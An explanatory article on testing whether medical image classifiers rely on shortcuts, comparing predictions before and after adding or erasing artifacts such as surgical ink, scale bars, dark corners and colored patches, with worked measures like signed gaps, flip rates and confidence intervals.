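# Adding and removing artifacts to test whether a model relies on a shortcut

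## What paired tests with and without an artifact measure

An image classifier is a program that labels pictures, for example marking a photograph of a mole as "malignant" or "benign". It learns from examples that people have labeled, and it can learn to use any feature that correlates with the label, even an irrelevant one. An artifact is a feature with no bearing on the correct label, such as a ruler beside the mole, a hospital's stamp on an X-ray or a watermark. In a paired artifact test, researchers add an artifact to an input or erase one from it, run the trained model on both versions and compare the outputs.

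The test checks for shortcuts, which are decision rules that use an artifact because it correlated with the label in the training data. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives an example. If most cows in the training photographs stand on grass, detecting grass works nearly as well as detecting cows, and a network that relies on grass will recognize cows in other pastures but miss a cow on a beach. Ordinary test data won't expose this, because researchers usually split one collection at random into training and test sets, so most of the test cows stand on grass too. *Stable but Wrong* (2026) describes a set of chest X-rays deliberately built with such a correlation. In the training set, every X-ray of an enlarged heart was taken front to back, and every X-ray of a normal heart was taken back to front. The classifier reached 97.9% accuracy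 on validation images with the same arrangement, but 39.6% on test images that reversed it.

### Why sorting real images is not enough

One check is to sort real test images by whether they contain the artifact and compare the model's accuracy on the two groups. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports a similar comparison for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by putting a drain into the chest. Performance fell when images with drains were removed from the test set. A drain shortcut would produce this drop, but a drain also marks a patient whose collapse has already been found and treated, as *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) points out, and those cases may be easier to detect for reasons unrelated to the drain. Artifacts can also occur together. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!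 Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) splits X-rays by the machine that took them, and one machine's images also have a letter "R" in the corner. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023) concludes that such comparisons can suggest shortcut learning but cannot confirm it.

Comparing different images with and without an artifact can greatly overstate the artifact's effect. In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) tested a skin-cancer classifier that correctly classified 99.9% of benign images containing a colored calibration patch but only 53.7% of benign images without one, a difference of 46 points. When they digitally erased the patches from the first group, the figure fell to 78.8%. The patch therefore accounts for about 21 of the 46 points, if the erasing did nothing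 else. The other 25 points remained after the patches were erased, and Nauta and colleagues suggest that the images with patches may have been easier to classify.

### Adding and erasing

Paired tests measure shortcut reliance, which is how much a model's prediction depends on the artifact when everything else stays the same. They compare the model's predictions on a counterfactual pair, which consists of an input and an edited version intended to differ only in the artifact. The edit either adds the artifact to an input that lacked it (injection) or erases it from an input that had it (removal). Removal usually uses inpainting, which fills the masked region with plausible generated pixels.

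Removing an artifact and injecting one test a model on different populations of inputs. Removal starts from inputs that had the artifact and shows how much the model's current behavior on them depends on it. To find out what would happen if the artifact appeared in inputs that lacked it, researchers use injection. In the skin images of Nauta and colleagues, the patches occurred only beside benign lesions, so removal could not test any malignant images. Injecting patches into malignant images tested a combination that was absent from the dataset but might occur in a clinic.

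The two gaps can therefore differ. Weng and colleagues trained a pneumothorax classifier on data in which every positive case had a drain, then used an image generator to remove drains from some test X-rays and add them to others. Removing a drain shifted the model's confidence by 0.04 on average, while adding one shifted it by 0.22 in the opposite direction. This may be because X-rays with a real drain contain many other features the model can use, so removing the drain has little effect. The generator may also be better at one edit than the other.

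### The measures

Let $f(x)$ be the model's probability that image $x$ is malignant. For pair $i$, write $x_i^{1}$ for the version with the artifact and $x_i^{0}$ for the version without, whichever of them is the real photograph. This keeps the sign the same for injection and removal. The difference within the pair is

$$\Delta_i = f(x_i^{1}) - f(x_i^{0}),$$

and over $n$ pairs the signed mean gap $G$ and the mean absolute gap $A$ are

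$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \Delta_i, \qquad A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i |\Delta_i|.$$

In causal inference terms, $G$ estimates the average effect of intervening on the artifact. $A$ does not show the direction of change, so it helps to also report the share of pairs that moved in each direction.

A flip is a pair in which the predicted class changes. If the model calls an image malignant when $f(x)$ reaches a threshold $t$, the flip rates in the two directions are

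$$F_{\uparrow} = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{i : f(x_i^{0}) < t \le f(x_i^{1})\}, \qquad F_{\downarrow} = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{i : f(x_i^{1}) < t \le f(x_i^{0})\}.$$

None of this needs the correct labels. Three further measures do: sensitivity (the share of malignant images that the model calls malignant), specificity (the share of benign images it calls benign) and accuracy (the share of all images it gets right). For each, the change is the value on the versions with the artifact minus the value on the versions without:

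$$\Delta\text{Sens} = \text{Sens}^{1} - \text{Sens}^{0}, \quad \Delta\text{Spec} = \text{Spec}^{1} - \text{Spec}^{0}, \quad \Delta\text{Acc} = \text{Acc}^{1} - \text{Acc}^{0}.$$

Here is an invented example. Someone pastes a ruler into six photographs that had none, and the threshold is 0.5. (The last column comes into play further down.)

| Image | True label | Without ruler | With ruler | Gap | Gap in logits |
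|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | malignant | 0.40 | 0.75 | +0.35 | +1.50 |
| B | malignant | 0.80 | 0.45 | −0.35 | −1.59 |
| C | malignant | 0.90 | 0.93 | +0.03 | +0.39 |
| D | benign | 0.46 | 0.52 | +0.06 | +0.24 |
| E | benign | 0.01 | 0.05 | +0.04 | +1.65 |
| F | benign | 0.20 | 0.13 | −0.07 | −0.51 |

The signed mean gap is 0.06/6 = +0.01, and the mean absolute gap is 0.90/6 = 0.15. The ruler changes the predicted class of half the images, but the signed gap is near zero because images A and B move by the same large amount in opposite directions and cancel. The signed gap alone would therefore make the ruler seem almost irrelevant to this model.

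Signed gaps near zero can also occur alongside a larger absolute gap in real data, where the pattern is harder to interpret. When Weng and colleagues trained a classifier for enlarged hearts on data where pacemakers were equally common among sick and healthy patients, its signed gaps were −0.01 and −0.02, and its absolute gap was 0.12. The model may respond to pacemakers differently from image to image. Alternatively, any edit may shift the output slightly up or down, and these shifts cancel in the signed gaps but not in the absolute gap. A control edit of the same kind and size that leaves the artifact unchanged helps distinguish these explanations.

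A and D cross the threshold upwards and B crosses it downwards, so $F_{\uparrow}$ = 2/6 and $F_{\downarrow}$ = 1/6. Sensitivity stays at 2/3 because the model now gets A right and B wrong. Specificity drops from 3/3 to 2/3 because the model now gets D wrong, and accuracy drops from 5/6 to 4/6. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the general relation between accuracy and flips. If a change from right to wrong is a harmful flip and a change from wrong to right is a correction, the fall in accuracy is the rate of harmful flips minus the rate of corrections. The rate of changed labels includes both, and with two classes it is their sum. Here accuracy falls by (2 − 1)/6 and the flip rate is (2 + 1)/6.

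Two accuracy figures reported separately therefore do not determine how many predictions changed; that requires the paired records. Suppose a paper reported only that sensitivity on the three malignant images was 2/3 both before and after the edit. The model could have classified the same two images correctly both times, with no predictions changing, or only one image correctly both times, with two predictions changing.

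### What a flip rate is a share of

A flip rate is hard to interpret without its denominator. Image B's flip to benign can be counted as one of six images (17%), one of three malignant images (33%), or one of the two malignant images that the model originally classified correctly (50%). All three rates are legitimate, but they are easy to mix up. The last is perhaps the one a doctor would most want to know.

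Nauta and colleagues seem to have used the wrong denominator when reporting the effect of inserting colored patches. They write that, with the patches, the classifier called benign 69.5% of the malignant images it had originally classified correctly. But sensitivity in the same experiment fell from 0.886 to 0.191, a drop of 0.695, so 69.5% must be a share of all the malignant images tested. Among those the classifier had originally classified correctly, the share is about 78%, so the damage is somewhat worse than their sentence implies.

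### Probabilities and logits

Image E barely registers in the probability column. It goes from 0.01 to 0.05, a gap of 0.04, less than image D's. Yet the odds of malignancy went from 1 in 99 to 1 in 19, a fivefold increase. The logit scale makes this visible:

$$\text{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

*Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) explains that a probability cannot go beyond 0 or 1 and flattens out as it gets close, while its logit has no limit. The paper also notes that machine-learning researchers usually use "logits" to mean the raw scores a network computes, one per class, before a final step called softmax turns them into probabilities. With two classes, $\text{logit}(p)$ equals the difference between the two raw scores.

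On this scale E moves by 1.65, more than any other image, and the signed mean gap becomes +0.28, nearly all of it due to E. In practice, the probability gap can understate an artifact's effect when a model's predictions are very confident. If the model gives nearly every benign image a probability of 0.001, an artifact could multiply the odds tenfold on all of them and the probability gap would still round to 0.01. The same effect would matter on a borderline image.

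Logits, by contrast, can make unimportant changes look large. A rise in probability from 0.0001 to 0.001 is a big jump in logits, but it wouldn't change a diagnosis. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), which studies how language models answer multiple-choice questions, adds that raw logit scales often differ between models, whereas probabilities can be compared. It seems best to report both, and to rely more on logits when the unedited predictions are close to 0 or 1.

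### An interval for the gap

Six images are a sample, and a different six would give a different gap. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the calculation for two models that answer the same questions, and it carries over directly to one model that classifies two versions of the same images. The standard error comes from the spread of the within-pair differences:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_i (\Delta_i - G)^2}, \qquad \text{95\% interval} = G \pm 1.96\,\text{SE}.$$

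For the ruler example, SE is 0.092. Treating the two columns as separate samples would give 0.197. The paired SE is smaller because most of the variation in either column comes from some moles looking much worse than others, and subtracting within each pair removes that variation. The same formula works for the change in accuracy, where each $\Delta_i$ is −1, 0 or 1.

The factor 1.96 assumes many pairs, about 100 according to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025). With the example's six pairs, Student's t distribution gives a factor of 2.57 and an interval from −0.23 to +0.25, so the effect could be sizable in either direction. Another option is the bootstrap, which redraws the sample many times with replacement to measure how much the average varies. An artifact test should redraw the paired differences rather than each condition separately, as *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026)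 does in its study of how models read values off bar charts.

Medical datasets often contain several images of one patient, which are not independent. Miller gives a clustered version of the formula for related items, which made the standard error about three times larger on one reading-comprehension benchmark. The absolute gap $A$ is above zero whenever the edit changes any output at all, so an interval around it that excludes zero is not evidence of a shortcut.

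### The assumption underneath

$G$ measures the model's response to the edit. This equals its response to the artifact only if the edit changes the artifact and nothing else the model uses. Otherwise, a larger sample narrows the interval around the estimate but does not remove the bias.

Adding or removing an artifact can also hide or change signs of the disease. A pasted object may cover part of the lesion, which led Nauta and colleagues to discard 131 of their 492 malignant test images by hand. Other unintended changes can be hard to see. Weng and colleagues warn that an image generator trained on data where disease and artifact occur together may alter signs of the disease when instructed to alter the artifact.

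A paired test can detect reliance on a shortcut even when the edit seems to change more than the artifact. In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) trained ten classifiers to detect effusion, fluid around the lungs, on data with an increasingly strong planted correlation between effusion and the direction of the X-ray beam. They then used a generator to switch the apparent direction. The share of predictions that changed rose from 11% with no planted correlation to 47% with the strongest, while the models' AUC on real images (a measure of how well they rank sick patients above healthy ones) stayed between 0.72 and 0.84. The test should detect this rise, but a planted shortcut can't explain the 11%, since that model was trained without one. In a separate check of the generator, another classifier recovered the original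 effusion status in only 72.6% of images after a switch of direction, compared with 82.7% after a change in the patient's apparent age. That classifier makes mistakes of its own, but the difference suggests that switching the direction also alters the visible fluid, so some of the changed predictions may be correct readings of the altered images.

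## Ink, scale bars and black frames on skin-lesion photographs

Researchers can avoid the flaws of image editing by changing the skin itself and photographing it again. Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) did this in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, using gentian violet, a purple ink that surgeons use to mark skin. They tested a melanoma-detection network that was already approved as a medical device in Europe. Its developers had trained it on more than 120,000 dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a lighted magnifier held against the skin.

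The team photographed 130 lesions (107 benign moles, or nevi, and 23 melanomas) with and without ink. They made a third set by manually cropping the pictures to the lesion, which removed the ink. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Image set | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 95.7% (22 of 23) | 84.1% (90 of 107) | 0.969 |
| With ink | 100% (23 of 23) | 45.8% (49 of 107) | 0.922 |
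| Cropped | 100% (23 of 23) | 97.2% (104 of 107) | 0.993 |

The network called 17 of the 107 nevi melanoma without ink and 58 with it, so at least 41 nevi crossed the threshold. Sensitivity could hardly change, because the ink pushed scores upward and the network already caught 22 of the 23 melanomas without it.

The AUC fell much less than the specificity. If ink raises most scores by a similar amount, the ranking that AUC measures barely changes, while many nevi cross the fixed threshold. Reporting only AUC would have made the ink's effect look fairly small.

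Winkler and colleagues suggest that ink may have been more common in the training photographs of melanomas than in those of other lesions, which would make it a shortcut. The paired photographs show that the network responds to ink, but they can't show what it learned this from.

### What the cropped images add

Cropping raised specificity to 97%, although removing the ink alone should only have returned it to about 84%, the level on the photographs that never had ink. The network classified 14 more nevi correctly than it had on those photographs. Cropping also cuts away surrounding skin and makes the lesion fill more of the picture, and either change could have helped the network.

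Specificity differs by 51 points between the marked and cropped sets, but by 38 points between the marked and unmarked sets. The extra 13 points come from another effect of cropping. Someone who has only marked photographs and crops out the ink would count those points as part of the ink effect. Crops of the unmarked photographs would have separated the two effects, but the study's three image sets did not include them.

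In the physical pair, real ink follows the creases of the skin and is photographed through the same lens and under the same lighting as everything else, so the network has no pasted edge to detect. But the pair consists of two exposures, and the doctor may hold the dermoscope at a slightly different angle, press harder or focus differently the second time. Two unmarked photographs of each lesion would show how much the scores vary for these reasons. Such variation seems unlikely to push the scores of 41 nevi in one direction, but it could easily matter for a smaller effect.

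### Six scale bars on the same photographs

The same group next tested the scale bar that shows a lesion's size. In *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021) digitally superimposed each of six bars from different manufacturers on photographs of 130 lesions, again 107 nevi and 23 melanomas. They ran the edited and unedited images, 910 in total, through Moleanalyzer-pro, a commercial network trained on more than 150,000 images.

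Without a scale bar, specificity was 87.9%. Four of the six bars reduced it significantly, to between 0% and 43.9%. With the bar that reduced it to 0%, the network classified all 107 nevi as melanomas. It still missed at least one real melanoma with that bar, since sensitivity did not exceed 95.7% with any of the bars.

Two bars also reduced the AUC significantly, from 0.953 to 0.848 and 0.520. Random ordering would give an AUC of 0.5, so in the worst case the bar not only raised the scores but also left the network barely able to tell the two kinds of lesion apart.

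The differences between bars are perhaps the most useful result for people who design these tests, because they show the risk of testing only one template, meaning one particular example of the artifact. A team that used only one of the two bars without a significant effect on specificity could have wrongly concluded that the network ignores scale bars in general, or, with a different bar, that they make it useless. It is unclear why some bars had so much more effect. Their size or contrast may matter, or some may have appeared beside melanomas more often in training.

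We can't conclude from these two studies that scale bars are worse than ink, because the network's results on unedited images also differ between them (sensitivity was 95.7% in the first and 87.0% in the second). Comparing the studies would mix the effect of the artifact with other differences.

### Letting the network suggest the artifact

Both studies began with an artifact the researchers already suspected. Mikołajczyk, Grochowski and Kwasigroch (2020) searched for candidate artifacts first in *Towards explainable classifiers using the counterfactual approach*. They trained a network to separate benign from malignant lesions and computed an attribution map for each image, which marks the pixels that contributed most to the prediction. They compressed each image to 10 numbers and its map to 20, joined the two lists, and grouped images whose combined lists were similar.

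This produced four groups. One consisted mostly of pictures with round or rectangular black frames, and another of light-colored lesions, often with a ruler. A person still had to look at the groups and propose that frames and rulers might be affecting the predictions. To test this, Mikołajczyk and colleagues inserted each artifact into images, a method now called counterfactual bias insertion. They chose insertion because they considered removal very complicated. Diffusion models that can erase a ruler came later.

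The black frame had the same size and position in every image. The rulers varied slightly in size, angle and position. The third insertion was a red circle at a random position. Such circles do not occur naturally in the skin-image collections considered.

The frame changed the network's output by an average of 31 percentage points for malignant lesions and 32 for benign ones. The corresponding averages were 2.2 and 1.2 points for the ruler, and 2.3 and 1.5 for the red circle. The change for a single image could be much larger, up to 64 points for the frame, 22 for the ruler and 16 for the circle.

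The network is unlikely to have learned a link between red circles and cancer, yet it responded to them about as much as to rulers. The ruler's small average effect could therefore be a response to any foreign object. The red circle is a poor comparison for the frame because a frame covers far more of the image. A white or skin-colored border of the same size would have been a better comparison.

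Mikołajczyk and colleagues report that adding a black frame changed the network's prediction to malignant for 197 of 884 lesions (22.29%). The number of benign images that the network called malignant rose from 31 to 228. It is unclear how many of the 884 lesions were benign, because the paper describes them as a random selection of both malignant and benign ones. The false-positive rate rose by 22 points if all 884 were in fact benign, or by 45 points (197 of 442) if only half were.

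In both cases 197 is a net figure. At most 31 images could have moved from malignant to benign, so between 197 and 228 moved from benign to malignant. Some of the paper's other numbers are also inconsistent. The text gives an average change of 33% for the frame, which is higher than the average for either class. An illustration shows a score rising from 0.1 to 0.89, which is more than the largest change in the results.

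Two later papers use more than one frame. *The (de)biasing effect of GAN-based augmentation methods on skin lesion images* (2022) inserts five frames, five rulers and several kinds of hair, copying the rulers and hair from real photographs. Large frames usually switched predictions from benign to malignant, as in the 2020 experiment, but thin frames usually switched them from malignant to benign. The 2020 result for a single frame therefore doesn't hold for frames in general, and averaging over large and thin frames could hide both effects.

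*Targeted Data Augmentation for bias mitigation* (2023) reports a much stronger response than 22%, with predictions for almost all samples switching from benign to malignant after a frame was inserted. Rulers also reduced accuracy, but less. Networks might learn to use frames because, by the paper's count, about 26% of malignant images had one, compared with 5% of benign images. Adding frames to images during training made the networks less sensitive to them, by a factor of 2.7 for one architecture and 57 for another.

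### Dark corners, real and artificial

Many black frames come from the dermoscope. Its lens is round and the photograph is rectangular, so the corners can come out dark. How much of the picture they fill depends on the zoom. Pewton and Yap (2022), in *Dark Corner on Skin Lesion Image Dataset*, labeled 9,810 images by hand, half of them melanomas. They found dark corners in 42% of the melanoma images and 12% of the others.

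They used artificial corners for two purposes, the first of which was to test a tool for removing corners. They pasted corners onto clean images from another collection, removed them and compared the results with the original images. For large corners, removal raised structural similarity to the originals from 0.35 to 0.96, where 1 means identical. For small corners, however, inpainting slightly increased the average pixel error, so the filled-in skin could look right without matching the original skin.

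The second purpose was to test a classifier, but on only one image. The network correctly classified a non-melanoma lesion when the picture had no corners or small ones, but predicted melanoma when Pewton and Yap pasted on medium or large corners. In heat maps, the areas most important to the prediction also shifted from the lesion to the edges of the picture. The example shows that artificial corners can change a prediction, but not how often they do.

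In a larger experiment on a different network, Moleanalyzer-pro, Sies, Winkler and colleagues (2021) added small, medium and large dark corners to photographs of 233 lesions (173 benign and 60 malignant), as reported in *Dark corner artefact and diagnostic performance of a market‐approved neural network*. Small and medium corners made little difference. Large ones, which cover about half the picture, reduced specificity from 96.5% to 87.9%, or 15 more false alarms among the 173 benign lesions. The AUC was almost unchanged (0.961 and 0.962), which is consistent with scores rising generally while the ranking of lesions stayed the same.

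A follow-up experiment shows that the rise isn't due only to networks learning the correlation that Pewton and Yap found between dark corners and melanomas. In *Dermoscopic dark corner artifacts removal*, Pewton, Cassidy and colleagues (2023) trained one network only on images without dark corners. They trained two others on the same images with artificial corners added to both classes, one with hard-edged corners and the other with blurred edges like those in real photographs. The results below are for real photographs with large dark corners, 423 of melanomas and 423 of other lesions.

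| Training images | Test images | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No corners | As photographed | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| No corners | Corners removed | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Hard-edged corners | As photographed | 0.96 | 0.13 |
| Blurred corners | As photographed | 0.39 | 0.80 |

The first network had no dark corners in its training data, so it could not have learned to associate them with melanoma. It still classified almost every lesion with large dark corners as melanoma. Pewton and colleagues point out that some melanomas are dark brown or black, so the network may have treated the dark area as part of a lesion. Whatever the reason, a strong response to a black frame, such as the one Mikołajczyk and colleagues inserted, does not by itself show that a network learned a shortcut from its training data.

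The specificity of 0.01 also overstates the effect of the corners. The same network's specificity was only 0.26 on images whose corners covered less than 1% of the picture, so it did badly on this test collection for other reasons too. The change from 0.01 to 0.50 after removal is better evidence because it compares the same lesions. But the removal method crops part of the dark border and enlarges the rest of the picture before filling the corners, so some of the improvement may come from the larger lesion, as with the cropped ink photographs.

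In the last two rows, training with hard-edged artificial corners hardly helped the network with real ones. Training with blurred corners raised specificity to 0.80, but the network missed 61% of the melanomas. The two kinds of corner differ mainly at the edge, yet they produced very different networks, so a test with hard-edged frames may give a poor estimate of the response to real dark corners.

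### Choosing between a real mark and a digital one

Physical marking gives the most realistic artifact, but it is slow, and it needs the patient present, so researchers can't apply it to the large archives of existing photographs. Each marking yields only one pair of photographs per lesion, so testing six inks would mean marking, photographing and cleaning the same skin six times. The ink study also included few melanomas, so the confidence interval for sensitivity with ink is wide, from 85.7% to 100%.

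An overlay needs only the original photograph. The scale-bar study produced 780 edited images from 130 photographs, and each edited image differed from its original only in the bar. Researchers can also vary the artifact's design, size and position, which is how they found the large differences between bars. How realistic an overlay looks depends on the object. A digital scale bar probably comes close to a real one because it is flat and has sharp lines. Ink would be harder to copy because its color varies with the skin underneath. An overlay can also cover part of the lesion, as some of the colored patches did.

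Black frames are the easiest to add, since a program can draw the same one on thousands of images and vary its thickness. Real dark corners depend on the zoom, so a photograph with large ones will often show a smaller lesion as well. A drawn frame blacks out the surrounding skin but leaves the lesion at its original size. Zooming out to produce real corners would change the size of the lesion too. A digital edit is therefore the better way to isolate dark corners, provided that its edge looks like a real one.

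Researchers could measure how much the realism of digital ink matters. They could photograph a lesion with and without ink, copy the ink from the first photograph onto the second, and compare the network's scores for the real and digital marks. If the scores matched closely on a hundred or so lesions, that would justify using the digital mark on a much larger collection. The image sets in these studies don't allow this comparison because none contains both a real and a digital version of the same mark on the same lesion.

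## Colored patches pasted onto and inpainted out of skin-lesion images

Most of the experiments with ink, scale bars and black frames only added the artifact. Nauta and colleagues both removed and added artifacts to test one classifier, erasing colored patches from benign images and pasting them into malignant ones. They retrained the classifier on images with the patches erased and repeated both tests. The retrained classifier still reacted strongly to pasted patches, and it is not clear why.

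The images came from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) archive, a public collection of skin photographs. Patches appeared in 8,973 of the 19,298 benign images (46%) and in none of the 2,506 malignant ones. *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (Penzel and Denzler, 2025) traces them to a study of moles in children, in which researchers placed the patches next to healthy lesions. That would explain why no malignant image has one. The patched images probably also differ from the others in more than the patch, since the patients were younger.

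Nauta and colleagues used VGG16, a standard image-recognition network pretrained on ordinary photographs. They froze the layers that extract visual features and trained only the last layers, which turn those features into a diagnosis. They used 80% of the images for training and 20% for testing. They set the probability threshold for malignancy at 0.4 rather than 0.5 to catch more cancers.

### Erasing a patch

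Erasing a patch requires a mask, which marks the patch's pixels. Nauta and colleagues reused masks from *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019). Rieger, Singh and colleagues had divided each photograph into segments with an algorithm called SLIC, then kept the segments whose average color was far from that of light skin. A patch usually forms its own segment because its color is so different from the skin's.

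Some masks left a rim of the patch uncovered. An inpainting model fills a hole based on the surrounding pixels, so an orange rim can lead it to fill the hole with orange and recreate the patch. To prevent this, Nauta and colleagues dilated the masks with a 9-by-9-pixel ellipse, which extended them by about four pixels on every side. A much wider border would have been more likely to cover any leftover color, but it would have replaced more of the real skin and perhaps part of the lesion.

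The inpainting model had first learned to fill rectangular holes in photographs of celebrities' faces. Nauta and colleagues trained it further on skin images without colored patches, cutting random ellipses near the edges of each image so that the holes resembled the patches in shape and position. If they had included images with patches, the correct filling for some holes would have been part of a patch, and the model could have learned to paint patches as well as skin. They had limited computing resources and stopped after 25 passes through the data, but note that longer training might have given better fillings.

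A generator isn't the only way to fill the hole. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification* took a simpler route with the same kind of patches.

*Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) describes how researchers covered each patch by hand with clean skin from another region. Copied skin has a natural texture, but it can leave a visible seam, and editing thousands of images by hand would take a long time.

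### Pasting a patch

To test injection, Nauta and colleagues cut patches out of benign images with the same kind of mask and pasted them into malignant test images. They discarded the 131 images in which a patch overlapped the lesion, which left 361.

The discarded images seem to have been easier to classify than the rest. The classifier detected 90.2% of all 492 malignant images but 88.6% of the 361 that remained, which means it detected about 95% of the discarded ones. Perhaps they showed larger lesions, which a pasted patch is more likely to overlap. Discarding them probably had little effect on the result, since Nauta and colleagues found no significant difference when they repeated the test with all 492 images.

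### What the two edits did

The signed gaps in the table below, calculated from the published averages, refer to the probability of malignancy.

| Classifier | Edit | Correct with patch | Correct without patch | Absolute gap | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Erased from benign images | 99.9% | 78.8% | 0.268 | −0.27 |
| Original | Pasted into malignant images | 19.1% | 88.6% | 0.462 | −0.46 |
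| Retrained | Erased from benign images | 99.9% | 99.3% | 0.044 | +0.01 |
| Retrained | Pasted into malignant images | 51.2% | 83.9% | 0.206 | −0.20 |

Erasing the patches raised the original classifier's probability of malignancy in 99.7% of the images, but changed the prediction in only 21.1%. Most of the probabilities started close to zero, so an average rise of 0.27 left them below the threshold of 0.4. With a lower threshold, the same rises would have produced more false alarms.

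The classifier caught 320 of the 361 cancers without pasted patches and 69 with them. This 69.5-point fall in sensitivity exactly matches the published flip rate, so the patches cannot have changed the prediction for any cancer from benign to malignant. Of the 320 cancers originally caught, the classifier missed 78% with patches, not the 69.5% given in the paper's text.

Patches had a similar effect on a very different classifier. *S²COPE* (2026) presents a method in which a vision-language model generates descriptions of visual features, such as "orange circular marker", and a small classifier called a probe makes the diagnosis. Inserting a patch made this system misclassify 74.9% of the malignant images it had first classified correctly. The 78% has the same denominator, so the two figures are at least roughly comparable. The strong effect of the patches is therefore not limited to VGG16.

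The choice of images alone may explain why the gap is larger for pasting than for erasing. A benign image with its patch erased still shows a harmless mole, often on a child's skin, and the classifier can use these cues. The malignant images started with high predicted probabilities of malignancy, so those probabilities had much more room to fall.

### Two checks on the editing

Part of each gap could come from the editing itself. To check the erasing, Nauta and colleagues took test images that had never contained a patch, cut out random ellipses and filled them with the inpainting model. The classifier's malignancy scores fell slightly, with sensitivity going from 0.902 to 0.870 and specificity from 0.537 to 0.559. Erasing real patches had raised the scores of almost every image, so a general response to inpainted skin can't explain that rise. The inpainting may even have made the measured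 effect of the patches a little too small.

This check doesn't test inpainting where a real patch was. A leftover rim of color there would keep the classifier's score low and make the patch seem less important than it is. The inpainted skin could also look wrong in a way that raises the score. For example, the inpainting model learned from the patch-free images, so if those show mostly adults, it may paint older skin into photographs of children.

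Nauta and colleagues also compared the filled images with the originals by structural similarity and found an average of 0.970. The edit leaves most of each image unchanged, so this value would be high even if the filled area looked poor.

In a small number of images, random inpainting lowered the predicted probability of malignancy by 0.2 or more. Many of the inpainted regions covered part of the lesion. A few others covered ruler markings, which are more common in malignant images, so the classifier may also have learned a ruler shortcut. A control edit at a random position can accidentally remove a second artifact, so the images with the largest changes are worth inspecting.

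The other check tested whether the pasted patches lowered the score by hiding signs of cancer, which could happen even though images with obvious overlaps had been discarded. Nauta and colleagues inpainted the area each patch would have covered and ran the classifier on the result. The scores stayed close to those of the original images, whereas the pasted patches had lowered them sharply. They show this in plots and give no sensitivity for the inpainted images, but the difference is clear enough to rule out hidden skin as the main cause.

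Neither check involved pasting a neutral object. A pasted patch may have a sharper outline than a real one, or lighting that doesn't match the rest of the photograph. Inpainting the same area doesn't introduce these flaws.

### Why the retrained classifier still reacted

Nauta and colleagues erased the patches from the benign training images and retrained VGG16 in the same way. The retrained classifier's predictions hardly changed when they erased patches from benign test images. But pasting patches into malignant images still lowered its sensitivity from 0.839 to 0.512, and the predicted probability of malignancy fell in 93.4% of them. With 361 pairs, the 95% interval for the 33-point fall in sensitivity is about ±5 points, so chance can't account for it.

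Nauta and colleagues suggest that the patches were unlike anything in the new training data, which could make the predictions unreliable. This is plausible because an unfamiliar object can consistently shift a network's predictions in one direction, as dark corners did for one of Pewton and colleagues' networks.

Other networks, however, ignored patches that they had never seen. Penzel and Denzler trained each of four network designs twice, once with patches in half of the mole images and once with no patched images. They then gradually blended patches into melanoma images and measured how much the output changed per step. The networks trained with patches reacted between about 9 and several hundred times as strongly as those trained without them. The test was small, with ten melanomas and five patches for each, and it used only melanomas that the networks already classified correctly. Still,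 it shows that novelty alone need not cause a large drop.

The frozen layers might explain the difference. Penzel and Denzler also tested networks trained only on ordinary photographs, and in three of the four designs these reacted clearly more to patches than the networks trained on patch-free skin images did. Penzel and Denzler suggest that recognizing colors is useful for ordinary photographs, while training on skin images teaches a network to focus on the lesion. In the VGG16 experiment, the layers that extract features were not trained on skin images. They may have kept passing on strong color signals, and the last layers could not learn to ignore these signals because their training data had no patched images.

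Flaws in the pasting are another possible cause. The best evidence on this comes from *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net* (Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues, 2023), which used the same 361 malignant images and the same pasted versions. PIP-Net is a classifier that detects learned image parts, called prototypes, and adds up the evidence each provides for a class. A person can inspect a prototype and switch it off. Pasting patches lowered PIP-Net's accuracy on the malignant images from 67.0% to 9.1%. After the researchers switched off the prototypes that responded to patches, pasting lowered accuracy only from 69.3% to 65.7%.

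The pasted patches therefore hid little that PIP-Net needed, and any flaws around them did not mislead it once the prototypes that respond to patches were switched off. But those prototypes may also respond to the sharp edges of pasted patches, so switching them off could have hidden the effect of the flaws too. VGG16 has no such prototypes to switch off, and it might respond to edges that PIP-Net ignores. The result makes pasting flaws less likely to be the main cause but does not rule them out.

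The retraining images may also have contained a cue. All the inpainted images were benign, so any trace of the editing was associated with that class, as the patches had been. Nauta and colleagues recognized this risk but saw little evidence that the classifier had learned to use inpainted skin. However, random inpainting lowered the retrained classifier's sensitivity by 7.5 points, compared with 3.2 points for the original, which may be a sign that it had. The larger drop could also have occurred because more of the retrained classifier's scores were close to the threshold, where a small shift can change the prediction.

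A pasted patch contains no inpainted skin, so even if the classifier learned to associate inpainted skin with benign lesions, that would not explain its response to the patch. Leftover color is a better candidate. If the dilated masks still missed the rim of some patches, the training set would have contained benign images with traces of bright color, and a whole patch could act as a stronger version of the same cue.

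The retrained classifier's results on benign images are only weak evidence against this, because those images already had low predicted probabilities of malignancy, and a further push toward benign could hardly lower them. Real patches in benign images produced a signed gap of +0.01, while pasted patches in malignant images produced −0.20. Measuring the gaps in logits might have revealed an effect in the benign images.

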